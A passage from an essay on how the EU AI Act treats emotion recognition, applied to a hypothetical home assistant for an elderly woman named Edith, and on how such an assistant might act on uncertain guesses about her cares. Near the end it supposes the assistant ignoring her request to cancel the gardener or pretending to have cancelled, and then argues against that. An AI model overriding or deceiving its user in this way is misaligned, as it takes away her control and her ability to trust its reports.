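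The European Union's AI Act restricts some of these methods. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which covers physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics such as a face or a voice. The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. The reasons its recitals give for the ban include limited reliability and the possibility that results from one group or setting may not hold for others.

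So if Kevin took a cookery course at a college, the college couldn't use a camera to infer whether he was enjoying it. The medical exception probably wouldn't help, because under the European Commission's guidelines it doesn't cover general monitoring of well-being. An assistant that inferred Edith's feelings from her voice at home would be high-risk but not banned. The ban doesn't seem to protect residents of a care home, because they don't work there, but a microphone in the lounge would also pick up staff who are at work.

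The Act distinguishes an expression from the emotion behind it. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that a system may note that a job candidate is smiling, but that concluding she is happy triggers the ban. According to Hogan Lovells, the guidelines on high-risk systems say that a provider can't avoid the rules by calling an angry emotion an angry "attitude". A provider that inferred emotions from people's faces probably couldn't avoid the rules by calling the result a "care" either.

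The Commission's guidelines say that the ban doesn't cover inference from text alone. Such inference doesn't seem to count as high-risk emotion recognition either, because the definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data. Edith's typing pattern could count as biometric data, since the guidelines treat keystrokes as behavioural biometrics, but the words she types don't. It is less clear whether the rules apply if she speaks and the assistant analyses only a transcript. A commentary in EUobserver criticizes the guidelines for leaving out text analysis, which AI chatbots widely use.

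The criticism seems fair in Edith's case. Her six remarks about the garden reveal at least as much about her as her tone of voice does, and an assistant could compile the whole list from text.

Other rules still apply to text. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the Act also bans applications that exploit people because of their age or disability, but that the guidelines on banned practices aren't legally binding. Data protection law covers personal information of any kind. The Future of Privacy Forum describes how the Hungarian data protection authority, without relying on the stricter rules for biometric data, ordered a bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices.

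Edith's daughter could reduce the intrusion by having the assistant remember only a few things Edith had chosen to say, with no recordings of her face or voice. The assistant would then miss some of what Edith cares about. But an attentive visitor would learn about the camellia just as well, and Edith would know the visitor was there.

### Acting on an uncertain inference

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% to 75% chance that Edith cares about her garden. That is enough to justify asking her about it. When frost is forecast, the assistant can tell her and ask whether she would like anything done. The question may save her camellia, and it wastes only a few seconds if the assistant is wrong. An open question is better than "You love your camellia, don't you?", because Edith may agree with that out of politeness, and the assistant would then count her agreement as further evidence.

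It could also remind her of things she would want to know, for example that the gardener comes on Thursday or that the garden programme she enjoyed is on again. Reminders need a little more restraint. If Edith forgets that the camellia has died and is happy talking about it, each reminder would make her grieve for it again, and her caring doesn't require the assistant to correct her.

Telling a carer can do more good than either, since the assistant can't move Edith's chair to the window or take her outside. It should normally ask Edith first, because she may have told it things she wouldn't tell her daughter. It should report what it observed along with what it concluded, for example that Edith brought up the garden six times and was worried on frosty nights. Her daughter can then check the conclusion that Edith cares about the garden against forty years of knowing her mother, instead of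 relying on the assistant's judgment.

Overriding a request is much harder to justify. Suppose Edith tells the assistant to cancel the gardener, and it ignores her or pretends to have cancelled because it thinks she cares about the garden. It would be right about what she cares about only 60% to 75% of the time. Even when it is right, she may be cancelling *because* she cares, if on his last visit the gardener cut back the camellia just before it flowered.

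It also can't assume that she has overlooked a conflict, as the grandfather who wanted a truck had. The assistant can find out by telling her that the gardener was going to cover the camellia and asking whether she still wants to cancel. If she does, it should cancel. If a request could do her serious and lasting harm, the assistant should bring in someone who can talk to her properly and judge whether she understands what she is asking for. That person would still need better grounds for overruling her than a machine's guess about what she cares about.

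The assistant also shouldn't treat Edith's other wishes as unimportant just because they don't come from cares. She probably doesn't care about biscuits the way she cares about the camellia. But when she asks for a biscuit for the twenty-first time, she wants one, and she should have it unless there is a medical reason against it.
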